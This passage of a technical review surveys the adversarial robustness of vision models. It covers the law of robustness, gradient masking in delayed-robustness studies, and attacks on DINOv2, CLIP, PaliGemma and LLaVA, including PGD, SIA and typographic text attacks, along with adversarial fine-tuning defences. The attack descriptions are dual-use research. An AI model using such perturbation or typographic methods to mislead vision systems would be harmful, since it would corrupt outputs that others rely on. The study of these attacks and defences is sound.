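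Training against larger perturbations lowers clean accuracy further. Singh and colleagues trained their ConvNeXt-B at 4/255, then fine-tuned it at 8/255 for another 25 epochs. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 30.4% to 33.2%, while its clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 71.7%.

Combining two networks can recover some of the accuracy lost on unaltered images. MixedNUTS, fourth in the ImageNet ranking, blends the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. Its clean accuracy is 81.5%, 2.9 points higher than the leading Swin-L's, and its robust accuracy is 58.5%, 1.2 points lower.

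## Reasons to expect robustness from size or long training

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so it would be convenient if ordinary training gave the same protection to networks that were large enough or trained for long enough. The best argument for size is a theorem showing that small networks cannot fit noisy data smoothly. The argument for long training is that, in some experiments, small networks seemed to become resistant to attack long after they had learned to classify.

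### The law of robustness

The theorem concerns a network's Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest rate at which its output can change. It is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs. A small $L$ guarantees robustness. Suppose a network outputs +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the sign decides the label. An attacker who moves the image by a distance $r$ changes the output by at most $Lr$, so the label cannot flip while $Lr$ is below 1.

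Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how small $L$ can be when a network with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy training points in $d$ dimensions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that

$$L\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the label noise, the part of the labels that no function of the image could predict, and $\Delta$ is how far the network's training error falls below $\sigma^2$. Fitting $n$ points takes only about $n$ parameters, but fitting them while keeping the Lipschitz constant small takes about $nd$.

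The proof uses the fact that a smooth function of many variables is nearly constant. On random inputs of length about 1, its output typically differs from its average by only $L/\sqrt d$. The chance that one fixed function matches $n$ random labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the bound.

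For ImageNet, $n$ is 1.28 million and $d$ is 150,528, so $nd$ is about 193 billion. The table gives $\sqrt{nd/p}$ for a network the size of ResNet-50 and for one with 22 billion parameters.

| Dimension $d$ | 25 million parameters | 22 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (every pixel value) | 88 | 3.0 |
| 1,505 (a hundredth of that) | 8.8 | 0.30 |
| 40 (an estimate of ImageNet's effective dimension) | 1.4 | 0.05 |

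The first row is the strongest case for scale. ImageNet pixel values typically differ from their average by about 0.23, so changing every value by 4/255 is a change of about 7% of an image's length on the theorem's scale. With a Lipschitz constant of 88, that could move the output by 6, which is enough to flip any label, while with a constant of 3 it could move the output by only 0.2.

The other rows matter because real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law still holds when the pixel count is replaced by a smaller "effective dimension". For ImageNet, which they count as 14 million images, they guess that this dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than the pixel count. They conclude that a good robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the adversarially trained networks of the time had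 0.1 to 1 billion. They call this reasoning highly speculative, and also mention the outside estimate of 40 for the effective dimension. If 40 is right, the law hardly constrains even a network with 25 million parameters, such as ResNet-50, and that network's vulnerability must have some other cause.

More data also raises the bound. If a 22-billion-parameter network had to fit a billion images with noisy labels, the value in the first row would be 83, almost the same as for the small network on ImageNet. Increasing model and data together, as developers usually do, therefore doesn't lower the bound. However, the bound applies only to networks whose training error falls below the noise level in the labels, and a model that sees each web image a few times may never reach that point.

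### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, meaning that smooth functions of the data concentrate tightly around their average. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property, but nobody has shown that photographs do. With a weaker form of concentration, Bubeck and Sellke obtain only $L\ge n\sqrt d/p$, which would lower the ImageNet requirement from 193 billion parameters to about 500 million. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) shows that the bound really is this much weaker for some distributions when the complexity of the model class far exceeds the number of data points.

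*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the isoperimetry assumption. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), its result for arbitrary bounded data includes a bound of order $n^{1/d}$. For ImageNet, this is barely above 1 when $d$ is the pixel count and about 1.4 when $d=40$. The apparent need for enormous networks therefore comes largely from assumptions about the data.

The theorem also uses $\ell_2$ distance and squared error, while most attacks in the literature use $\ell_\infty$ and most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy. These gaps are less serious because Bubeck and Sellke expect a version for $\ell_\infty$ to hold, and *Does Order Matter* describes later work that covers common classification losses.

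### Why a lower bound does not promise robustness

The law rules out smooth fits by small networks, but it sets no upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of large ones, and ordinary training does not search for the smoothest solution.

Bubeck and Sellke show that about $nd$ parameters suffice for a smooth fit by constructing a function that has a smooth bump of height $y_i$ around each training point $x_i$ and is zero elsewhere. This function fits every label and has a small Lipschitz constant, but it outputs zero for a new image far from all the training images, so it is useless as a classifier. A network with any larger number of parameters can also fit the same points with a much steeper function.

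Mahmood and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 can serve as a test of the law. The dataset has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. Their ViT-L/16 has 307 million parameters, about twice that threshold, and using the effective dimension could lower the threshold further. AutoAttack's version of PGD still reduced the model's accuracy to 0% at about 8/255. Exceeding the threshold by a factor of two therefore did not make the network robust, although this is not decisive because the law leaves out constants.

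Bubeck and Sellke support their law with the experiments of Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. This is a fair match for the law's prediction of 1 to 10 million parameters for an effective dimension between 15 and 150. But Mądry and colleagues trained these networks adversarially, so the comparison supports the view that adversarial training needs large networks, as the AdvXL results also suggest, and is not evidence about the effect of size alone.

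### Self-attention has no global Lipschitz bound

The product of the layers' largest stretching factors is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of a convolutional or fully connected network. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

The argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Token $i$ gives token $j$ the score $a\,x_i x_j$. If $x_i=0$, all its scores are zero, so it attends equally to every token and outputs their plain average. At that point, the output changes with $x_i$ at a rate of $a$ times the variance of the tokens, plus a small constant, and the variance can be arbitrarily large.

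With $a=1$ and three tokens at 0, 100 and −100, the first token's output is 0. Moving that token to 0.01 changes its scores for the other two to 1 and −1 and raises its output to about 57. If the other two tokens are at 1,000 and −1,000, moving the first from 0 to 0.001 raises its output to about 575.

A trained vision transformer never receives such inputs. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and normalisation layers rescale the tokens before each attention layer, so the tokens stay within a fixed region. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih point out that attention has a Lipschitz constant on any bounded region, though it may be very large. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) showed that for token vectors of limited length, the constant grows at most like $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens. For the 197 tokens of a ViT/16, $\sqrt N$ is about 14, and the bound multiplies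 this by factors that depend on the sizes of the weights and tokens. They measured growth closer to $N^{1/4}$ in the language model BERT on real text, but they did not test vision models.

The $\sqrt N$ growth occurs when one token captures the attention of most of the others. Every output then copies that token, so a small change to it changes all $N$ outputs by a similar amount. Lovisotto and colleagues' patches capture attention in a similar way.

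The missing global bound therefore makes guarantees harder to prove for transformers, but it doesn't show that trained transformers are easier to fool than CNNs. Even a finite bound is often too loose to help. If each of 50 layers could at most double a distance, the bound for the whole network would be about $10^{15}$, too large to guarantee robustness at any radius an attacker would use.

### Delayed robustness

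The other argument is that long training can make a network more robust. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) kept training small networks long after their accuracy on test images had levelled off, and attacked them with PGD along the way. Accuracy under attack stayed low at first and then rose steeply. They called this delayed robustness and treated it as a form of grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data.

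The study's most striking example is a ResNet18 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 training steps and nearly equalled its clean accuracy after 200,000. The smallest attack radius was 0.03, or about 8/255. At that radius, even the record adversarially trained network loses 20 points of accuracy. A result that good from ordinary training is a reason to suspect that the attack was too weak, especially since PGD took only ten steps outside MNIST.

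The experiments also covered CNNs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a ResNet18 on Imagenette, and a four-layer fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST digits. More layers, wider layers and more correctly labelled data all made the rise start earlier, which would connect the effect to scaling. Batch normalisation, which rescales features during training and is standard in ResNets, prevented the rise or greatly delayed it.

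Humayun and colleagues explain the effect through the geometry of ReLU networks. Such a network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. Some neuron switches on or off at each boundary between regions. Late in training, fewer boundaries lay close to the training images, and boundaries gathered near the places where the predicted label changes. They call this region migration and argue that the larger linear regions around images make the network robust.

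That last step is weak, because a linear function can be very steep. The toy linear score from the first section has no boundaries, yet a perturbation of 4/255 moved it by 23.6. The measurements also covered only boundaries within about 0.005 of each image, whereas a CIFAR-10 perturbation that uses the full radius of 0.03 has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.7, more than 300 times that distance.

### A stronger attack on the same networks

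van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, reproduced the effect and traced most of it to weak attacks and numerical problems. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the cause was gradient masking. Long training keeps increasing the logits until rounding wipes out the gradient, as in the earlier example of logits multiplied by 1,000. The group's remedy was to shrink the logits until no two differed by more than 20 before computing the gradient.

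Networks trained with a squared-error loss have no softmax to saturate. There, the problem was the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\frac{\gamma\,m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\delta}$$

Here $m_t$ is a running average of the gradient, $v_t$ a running average of its square, $\gamma$ the learning rate and $\delta$ a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$. Once a network fits its data, the gradients become tiny, but the division still turns them into steps of nearly full size. If the gradients are around $10^{-6}$, raising $\delta$ to $10^{-4}$ makes the steps about 100 times smaller. With the usual $\delta$, the loss became unstable and many neurons stopped responding to any training image.

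Correcting these problems removed delayed robustness from the MNIST networks. A larger $\delta$ or a modified version of Adam was enough with squared error, and switching from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic was enough with cross-entropy. Higher precision only postponed the apparent robustness in ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps, but stronger attacks at a radius of 0.06 reduced their accuracy to almost zero.

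Some MNIST networks that had gone through unstable training kept part of their robustness even under the stronger attacks. van den Beemt and colleagues suggest that a better attack might break them, or that the loss of neurons leaves a smaller and genuinely more robust network. The ResNet result is for a radius of 0.06, about 15 pixel levels, so it does not rule out a small gain against much fainter perturbations.

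### Massive activations

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied such faint perturbations in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* and proposed a mechanism for region migration. Massive activations are a few values inside a network that grow far larger than the rest, to about 2,000 in a ViT Small and 15,000 in a ResNet18. In vision transformers, they are in the class token. Massive activations usually appear in early layers, and residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, carry them forward.

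The proposed mechanism is geometric. A neuron with weights $w$ and offset $b$ switches on or off where $w\cdot x+b=0$, and the distance from the features $x$ to that boundary is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|}.$$

Suppose $w$ has length 1, its weight on one coordinate is 0.1, and $b=0$. If that coordinate holds 2,000 and the remaining features have a combined length of 5, the distance to the boundary is at least 0.1 × 2,000 − 5 = 195. If that coordinate is set to zero, the distance is at most 5. A large enough activation keeps the features far from every boundary, as long as every neuron gives it enough weight. Fahradyan and colleagues proved this for fully connected ReLU networks with residual connections.

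The proof does not cover attention or normalisation layers, which is a serious gap for transformers. Layer normalisation rescales each token before further processing. In a token of 192 numbers, the usual width of a ViT Tiny, a single dominant value comes out at no more than about 14 before learned rescaling, whether it started at 2,000 or 2 million. Like region migration, the theorem concerns boundaries and doesn't limit how steep the network is between them.

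The group ran all four AutoAttack attacks on images, which makes masked gradients a less likely explanation than in the PGD experiments. The gradient attacks ran for only 10 steps instead of the standard 100, and Square Attack used 2,000 queries instead of 5,000. The radius was 0.03 for a fully connected network on MNIST, but only 0.0025 for a ResNet18 and a ViT Tiny on CIFAR-10 and for a ViT Small on Imagenette. In all these cases, massive activations, region migration and accuracy under attack rose together late in training.

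To test whether the activations cause the effect, they set the four largest to zero in the trained ViT Tiny and compared the result with zeroing four at random. They counted how many predictions stayed the same under attack, whether correct or not.

| ViT Tiny on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Predictions unchanged under attack | Boundaries near the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
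| Four largest activations set to zero | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| Four random activations set to zero | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |

The drop from 39.84% to 21.88% is large, although the percentages suggest a sample of only 128 images, which would make it a drop from 51 images to 28. It shows that the network depends on these activations, but it is weaker evidence that they protect against attack. Removing them also lowered clean accuracy by 12.5 points, and a damaged network may be easier to push from one label to another. Zeroing random activations does not control for this, since it did almost no damage. A better control would damage the network equally in some other way.

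### From small networks to large pretrained ones

The small perturbation radius is the main limit on what these results mean for security. A perturbation of 0.0025 is about 0.64 of a pixel level, too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record. Even so, the attack changed about 60% of the unmodified ViT Tiny's predictions. Any robustness from massive activations falls well short of what adversarial training provides at 4/255.

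The networks and training schedules also differ from those of large vision models. In their usual forms, ViT Tiny and ViT Small have about 6 million and 22 million parameters. The MNIST network in Humayun and colleagues' study trained for 100,000 steps with 200 digits per step, so it saw each of its 1,000 digits 20,000 times. A large model trained on web images may see each image only a few times. More data made the effect appear earlier in the small experiments, but the same group found no sign of region migration when they trained a ResNet18 with batch normalisation on the full ImageNet.

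The only evidence at a larger scale comes from language models. In Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, Fahradyan and colleagues saw massive activations and resistance to attack increase together during pretraining. The attacks changed word vectors, so their radii cannot be compared with pixel changes. The researchers ran the suppression test on only one of these models, the 160-million-parameter Pythia, and only 6.64% of its predictions stayed the same under attack. Massive activations grew with model size in three families of language models, but the study doesn't show that robustness grew with them.

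## Direct attacks on large pretrained encoders

Researchers have also attacked large pretrained vision models directly, rather than extrapolating from theorems and small networks. Most of these models are encoders, which turn an image into a vector called an embedding. Other software then uses the embedding to classify, search for or describe the image. Many systems can share one encoder, so a perturbation that disrupts the embedding can disrupt all of them.

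### DINOv2 at three sizes

DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked versions with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters. In the image retrieval task they used, the system is given a photograph of an Oxford landmark and ranks a collection of photographs by how closely their embeddings match that of the given photograph. The correct results are other photographs of the same landmark.

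The score is called mean average precision (mAP), as in object detection, but here it measures the quality of a ranking. At each correct photograph in the list, precision is the share of results up to and including it that are correct. The mAP is the average of these values for each query, then averaged over all queries. If a query has two correct photographs and the system ranks them first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision for that query is 75%.

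The attacker had the weights and could change each pixel value by at most 3/255. The aim was to find an altered image $x'$ whose embedding $f(x')$ pointed as far as possible away from the original one:

$$\max_{x'}\;-\cos\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |x'_i-x_i|\le \tfrac{3}{255}$$

Each attack took 50 steps, with a combined length of up to four times the radius. This left plenty of room to change direction, unlike the PGD settings in some of the 2021 tests. The attacks included PGD, its momentum version, and the structure invariant attack (SIA), which averages gradients over many randomly transformed copies of the image.

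| DINOv2 network | Parameters | Unaltered images | PGD | Momentum | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/14 | 21 million | 84.46% | 0.46% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| ViT-B/14 | 86 million | 88.17% | 0.46% | 0.50% | 0.87% |
| ViT-L/14 | 300 million | 88.91% | 0.46% | 0.65% | 1.56% |

A fourteenfold increase in parameters gave no protection at this radius. The score rises slightly with size under SIA, but under PGD it is 0.46% at all three sizes, which suggests that PGD reached the bottom of the scale. An embedding that points away from where it should puts the correct photographs last in the ranking, which is worse than a random order. With every network at the bottom, the test can't show whether the larger ones would have done better against smaller perturbations.

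The smallest network failed on other tasks too. Its accuracy at classifying photographs fell from 94.9% to zero under PGD, and its error at estimating depth rose almost twelvefold. The study is mainly about a defence that reduces each image to a few colour levels before it reaches the encoder, and this defence worked better with the larger networks.

*Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (Rando, Naimi and colleagues, 2022) tested DINOv2's predecessor at a much smaller radius as well. Under PGD at 0.001, which is about a quarter of a pixel level and too small a change for an ordinary image file to store, the 21-million-parameter DINO kept 49.6% accuracy on ImageNet and the 85-million-parameter one kept 56.8%. Their clean accuracies differed by only 1.1 points, so the larger network was somewhat more resistant. At 0.03, or nearly 8 levels, both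 fell to 0.0%. A supervised ViT-B/16 kept 47.7% at the smaller radius and 0.7% at the larger one. Size and self-supervised training may therefore help a little against very small changes.

Belousov and colleagues also attacked PaliGemma, which combines a language model with SigLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions. Under SIA, its accuracy fell from 95.9% to 71.0% on yes-or-no questions about images, and from 77.1% to 32.7% on questions whose answers were neither yes-or-no nor numbers. PaliGemma appeared much more resistant than DINOv2, but the attack on it was less direct, because it only pushed SigLIP's output away from the original and didn't use the question or the language model. Guessing alone also gets many yes-or-no questions right. PGD at the same radius left accuracy at 82.4% and 51.8%, so it missed many perturbations that SIA found, and a better attack than SIA could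 well lower the scores further.

### CLIP on sixteen datasets

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. The training pulls the embedding of each image towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The pair can then classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption $t_k$ for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and the system picks the class whose caption has the embedding closest in direction to that of the image:

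$$\hat y=\arg\max_k\;\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the image encoder and $\psi$ is the text encoder. The captions stay fixed, so the cosine similarities act as logits, and an attacker can run PGD on the model as on any other classifier.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, attacked CLIP with ten-step PGD on 16 datasets. The table shows the results for six of them and the average across all 16.

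| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.69% | 1.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.12% | 0.74% |
| Food-101 | 83.88% | 0.70% |
| Stanford Cars | 52.02% | 0.02% |
| STL-10 (ten everyday classes) | 96.40% | 11.0% |
| Caltech-101 (everyday objects) | 85.66% | 14.67% |
| Average of 16 datasets | 61.51% | 2.70% |

Changing each colour value by one level (1/255) made CLIP misclassify nearly every image. About four fifths of the remaining accuracy came from three datasets of everyday objects, STL-10, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256. At 4/255, average accuracy fell to 0.09%. The attack was fairly weak, with only ten steps, but accuracy was already so low that a stronger one could hardly change the conclusion.

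Despite these results, Xing and colleagues argue that CLIP has an inherent ability to defend itself. They found that small random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of an unaltered one. Their defence uses this difference to detect attacks, then applies a second perturbation, of up to 4/255, to move the image away from its current embedding. This raised average accuracy at 1/255 from 2.70% to 39.17% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.8 points. The attacker in this test had CLIP's weights but did not know about the second perturbation. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can get around defences of this kind, so the 39.17% does not measure CLIP's own robustness.

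### Six CLIP encoders and ordinary classifiers

OpenAI released CLIP with image encoders of several sizes, both ResNets and vision transformers. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) attacked six of them at 8/255 in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*. The table compares the one-step FGSM with the basic iterative method (BIM), which works like PGD without a random start. The last column gives the median size, converted to pixel levels, of the changes found on ImageNet by DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that will fool the network.

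| CLIP image encoder | ImageNet, FGSM | CIFAR-10, FGSM | Both datasets, BIM | Smallest change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.9% | 35.3% | 0% | 0.05 levels |
| ResNet-101 | 8.6% | 45.7% | 0% | 0.08 levels |
| ResNet-50x4 | 12.2% | 54.0% | 0% | 0.08 levels |
| ResNet-50x16 | 14.6% | 62.8% | 0% | 0.13 levels |
| ViT-B/32 | 10.2% | 26.8% | 0% | 0.20 levels |
| ViT-B/16 | 6.7% | 30.2% | 0% | 0.23 levels |

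The first four rows are in order of size. The smallest and largest ResNets both have zero accuracy under BIM, although the largest does far better under FGSM. Mahmood and colleagues had seen the same pattern in networks trained without text. The smallest change, shown in the last column, does grow with size, from 0.05 to 0.13 levels, but this increase would make no difference to an attacker limited to one level.

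Ordinary ImageNet classifiers were somewhat more robust. The median change DeepFool needed was 0.51 levels for a standard ResNet-50, ten times as much as for CLIP's, and 1.02 levels for a standard ViT-B/16, over four times as much as for CLIP's. These ratios may exaggerate CLIP's weakness, because the medians cover all test images, and CLIP's ResNet-50 mislabels about 40% of them before any attack, compared with 24% for the standard one. If mislabelled images count as needing no change, they lower CLIP's median more than the standard network's. The standard networks' advantage hardly matters at 8/255, where their accuracy under BIM was at most 2.1%.

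Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is also more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, but their results are mixed. They compared zero-shot CLIP with standard networks that had a new final layer trained on CIFAR-10. CLIP's transformers did worse than the standard ones under most attacks, but its ResNets did better under several. When the attacker could only query the network, CLIP's ResNet-50 kept 17.7% accuracy and the standard one 1.1%. When the attack was crafted on a ResNet-152, CLIP's ResNet-50 kept about 62% and the standard one 42%, perhaps because the standard network had more in common with the ResNet-152.

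On CIFAR-10, the standard ViT-B/16 kept 91.1% accuracy under BIM at 8/255, but DeepFool reduced it to 0% at the same radius. The BIM attack must have failed, since it should have found adversarial examples too. An average that includes the 91.1% makes the standard networks look more robust than they are.

The benchmark gives no evidence that training on hundreds of millions of captioned images makes a network harder to attack, although CLIP handles natural changes such as drawings much better than standard classifiers do. This agrees with Shao and colleagues' 2021 finding about clean pretraining. But the networks compared differ in data, training objective and final classifier, so the benchmark can't show which of these makes CLIP easier to attack on ImageNet.

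### The report that CLIP beat a robust network

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, reported that CLIP resisted FGSM better than XCiT-L12, a transformer adversarially trained by Debenedetti and colleagues. Zhang and Liu's team needed CLIP to be hard to fool because they wanted to use it to check whether altered test images still showed the right object. Their evidence comes from a targeted attack, which pushes each network's prediction from the true class towards a chosen wrong one.

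| Attack step | CLIP, true class | CLIP, target class | XCiT-L12, true class | XCiT-L12, target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 0.5% | 74.4% | 7.3% |
| 40 | 40.1% | 13.6% | 25.6% | 31.2% |
| 60 | 21.8% | 21.4% | 14.1% | 47.6% |
| 80 | 18.1% | 33.4% | 13.4% | 52.1% |

The percentages are the probabilities that each network assigned to the two classes. After 40 steps, XCiT-L12 assigned a higher probability to the target class than to the true one, but CLIP did not. By step 80 both did, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

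This comparison is too limited to rank the two networks, because it reports no perturbation radius and no accuracy over a test set. The radius matters because adversarial training protects a network only up to about the radius used in training, so XCiT-L12 could fail beyond that radius and still be far more robust within it. XCiT-L12 also started with a higher probability for the target class (7.3%), so the attack had to raise it less. Over the 80 steps, the target's probability rose about sevenfold for XCiT-L12 and 64-fold for CLIP.

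The attack is also odd because FGSM takes only one step, while the table follows an attack that continues for 80. If the attack did use single steps, its results would be weak evidence of robustness. CLIP's largest ResNet, for example, kept 62.8% on CIFAR-10 under FGSM and nothing under BIM. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, found a similar gap for ConvNeXt-L. On ten ImageNet classes that it had classified perfectly, it kept 89.4% under FGSM at a radius of 0.1 and 8.4% under PGD.

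A single-step attack such as FGSM can do less damage when it is allowed larger perturbations. In Rando and colleagues' tests, ResNet-50's accuracy under FGSM rose from 8.0% to 24.3% as the perturbation radius grew from 0.03 to 0.1. Every image allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.1, so a well-optimised attack would have done at least as much damage at the larger radius.

Tests with iterative attacks suggest the opposite. XCiT-L12 has 47.6% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation radius of 4/255, while CLIP averaged 0.09% at the same radius in Xing and colleagues' tests. The datasets differ, but that can't plausibly explain so large a gap.

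Zhang and colleagues add that gradient masking could protect a deployed CLIP. But an attacker could download the public weights and use them to compute unmasked gradients.

### Words as an attack

Training on captioned images also gave CLIP a weakness that ordinary classifiers barely have. If someone writes "boathouse" on a picture of a bald eagle, CLIP may label the picture a boathouse. This typographic attack requires only the name of the wrong class, without access to the model's weights or gradients and without queries. The words are plainly visible, so the attack falls outside the usual limits on pixel changes and is closer to an adversarial patch.

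Wang and colleagues built a test of this from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they picked a wrong class at random and wrote its name on the image at eight fixed positions. The attack succeeds if the network outputs that class.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 68.7% | 0.03% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 59.9% | 22.6% | 40.4% |
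| CLIP ResNet-50x16 | 70.7% | 28.0% | 50.2% |
| Standard ViT-B/16 | 84.2% | 80.1% | 0.02% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 45.1% | 13.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 66.9% | 45.6% | 25.1% |

The standard networks show how much of the damage comes from covering parts of the picture. ResNet-50 lost 7.5 points but almost never gave the written answer, while CLIP's ResNet-50 lost 37 points and gave the written answer for two in five images. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to internal units in CLIP that respond both to a picture of a thing and to its written name. These units help during training because the words in an image often also appear in its caption. A standard classifier learns from numbered classes, so its training does not similarly reward connecting the word "boathouse" with boathouses.

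Greater size did not help here. From ResNet-50 to ResNet-50x16, clean accuracy rose by 11 points and the attack success rate rose by 10. ResNet-101 was a slight exception, giving the written answer a little less often than ResNet-50 (37.8%). ViT-B/16 was fooled about twice as often as ViT-B/32, which has the same width and depth but uses larger patches. Smaller patches may make text easier to read.

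A similar test on CIFAR-10 gave attack success rates of 77% to 99% against CLIP. The ImageNet version is the better test, because text at four positions hides much of a 32 by 32 picture. The standard ResNet-50 rarely chose the written class, but it still classified only 13.9% of these CIFAR-10 images correctly.

### The same encoder after adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP allows a controlled comparison because the architecture, size and original pretraining stay the same. The two common methods are TeCoA and FARE, and *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still used both as baselines.

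TeCoA is ordinary adversarial training applied to zero-shot classification. With $z$ for the attacked image and $y$ for its correct class, it trains the image encoder to lower

$$\max_{|z_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}} .$$

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, pointed out two problems with this. The loss involves only the captions of the training classes, so the embeddings of other things may shift in harmful ways. It also depends only on the direction of an embedding and not on its length, while many systems built on CLIP use both. Their own method, FARE, needs no labels or captions. It keeps the embedding of the attacked image close to the one that the original encoder $\phi_{\text{org}}$ gave the unaltered image:

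$$\max_{|z_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

They proved that this also preserves zero-shot classification. If fine-tuning moves an image's embedding by a distance $d$, its cosine similarity with any caption changes by at most $2d/\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2$, so a shift of 5% of the embedding's length changes the similarity by at most 0.1.

Xing and colleagues trained their own versions of both methods on TinyImageNet, a set of small images, using two-step PGD. They also fine-tuned CLIP on the same images without any attack, which separates the effect of the adversarial examples from that of the extra training. The table gives averages over their 16 test datasets.

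| CLIP version | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 1/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 61.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 55.8% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| TeCoA | 1/255 | 40.3% | 26.5% | 6.5% |
| FARE | 1/255 | 51.0% | 20.0% | 1.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 35.6% | n/a | 10.0% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 46.2% | n/a | 3.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy at 1/255 by only 0.2 points, while TeCoA raised it by 23.8 and FARE by 17.3, so nearly all of the gain comes from the adversarial examples. Clean accuracy fell by 21.3 points with TeCoA and 10.5 with FARE. It also fell by 5.7 points with ordinary fine-tuning, so part of the drop comes from training on a narrow dataset.

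TeCoA lost clean accuracy mainly on images unlike those in its training set. Its accuracy rose from 57.6% to 70.9% on TinyImageNet, the training set, but dropped from 83.9% to 30.0% on Food-101, where FARE kept 55.3%. This pattern fits Schlarmann and colleagues' objection about captions outside the training classes.

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned a larger encoder, CLIP's ViT-L/14, on ImageNet with ten-step PGD. They then put it into LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, without retraining any other part. They tested the combined model with 100-step attacks in low numerical precision, then ran slower attacks in higher precision on the images where the first attacks had failed. The table shows accuracy on a standard set of questions and a caption score, which can exceed 100.

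| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Questions, clean | Questions, 2/255 | Questions, 4/255 | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% | 98.4 | 30.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% | 109.9 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% | 88.3 | 35.3 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% | 102.4 | 40.9 |

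With the original encoder, LLaVA answered no question correctly at 4/255. With a FARE encoder trained at that radius, LLaVA answered 30.5% correctly, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell by 6.2 points. FARE does better here than in the zero-shot tests, especially on captions, probably because LLaVA's language model was trained on the original embeddings and FARE changes them less.

The fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet, or about 2.6 million images, whereas CLIP's original training processed 12.8 billion. Even with ten attack steps per image, the fine-tuning used only about 0.2% as much computation as the original training. It gave the encoder resistance to attacks that the original training had not, though less than AdvXL achieved by training adversarially from the start.

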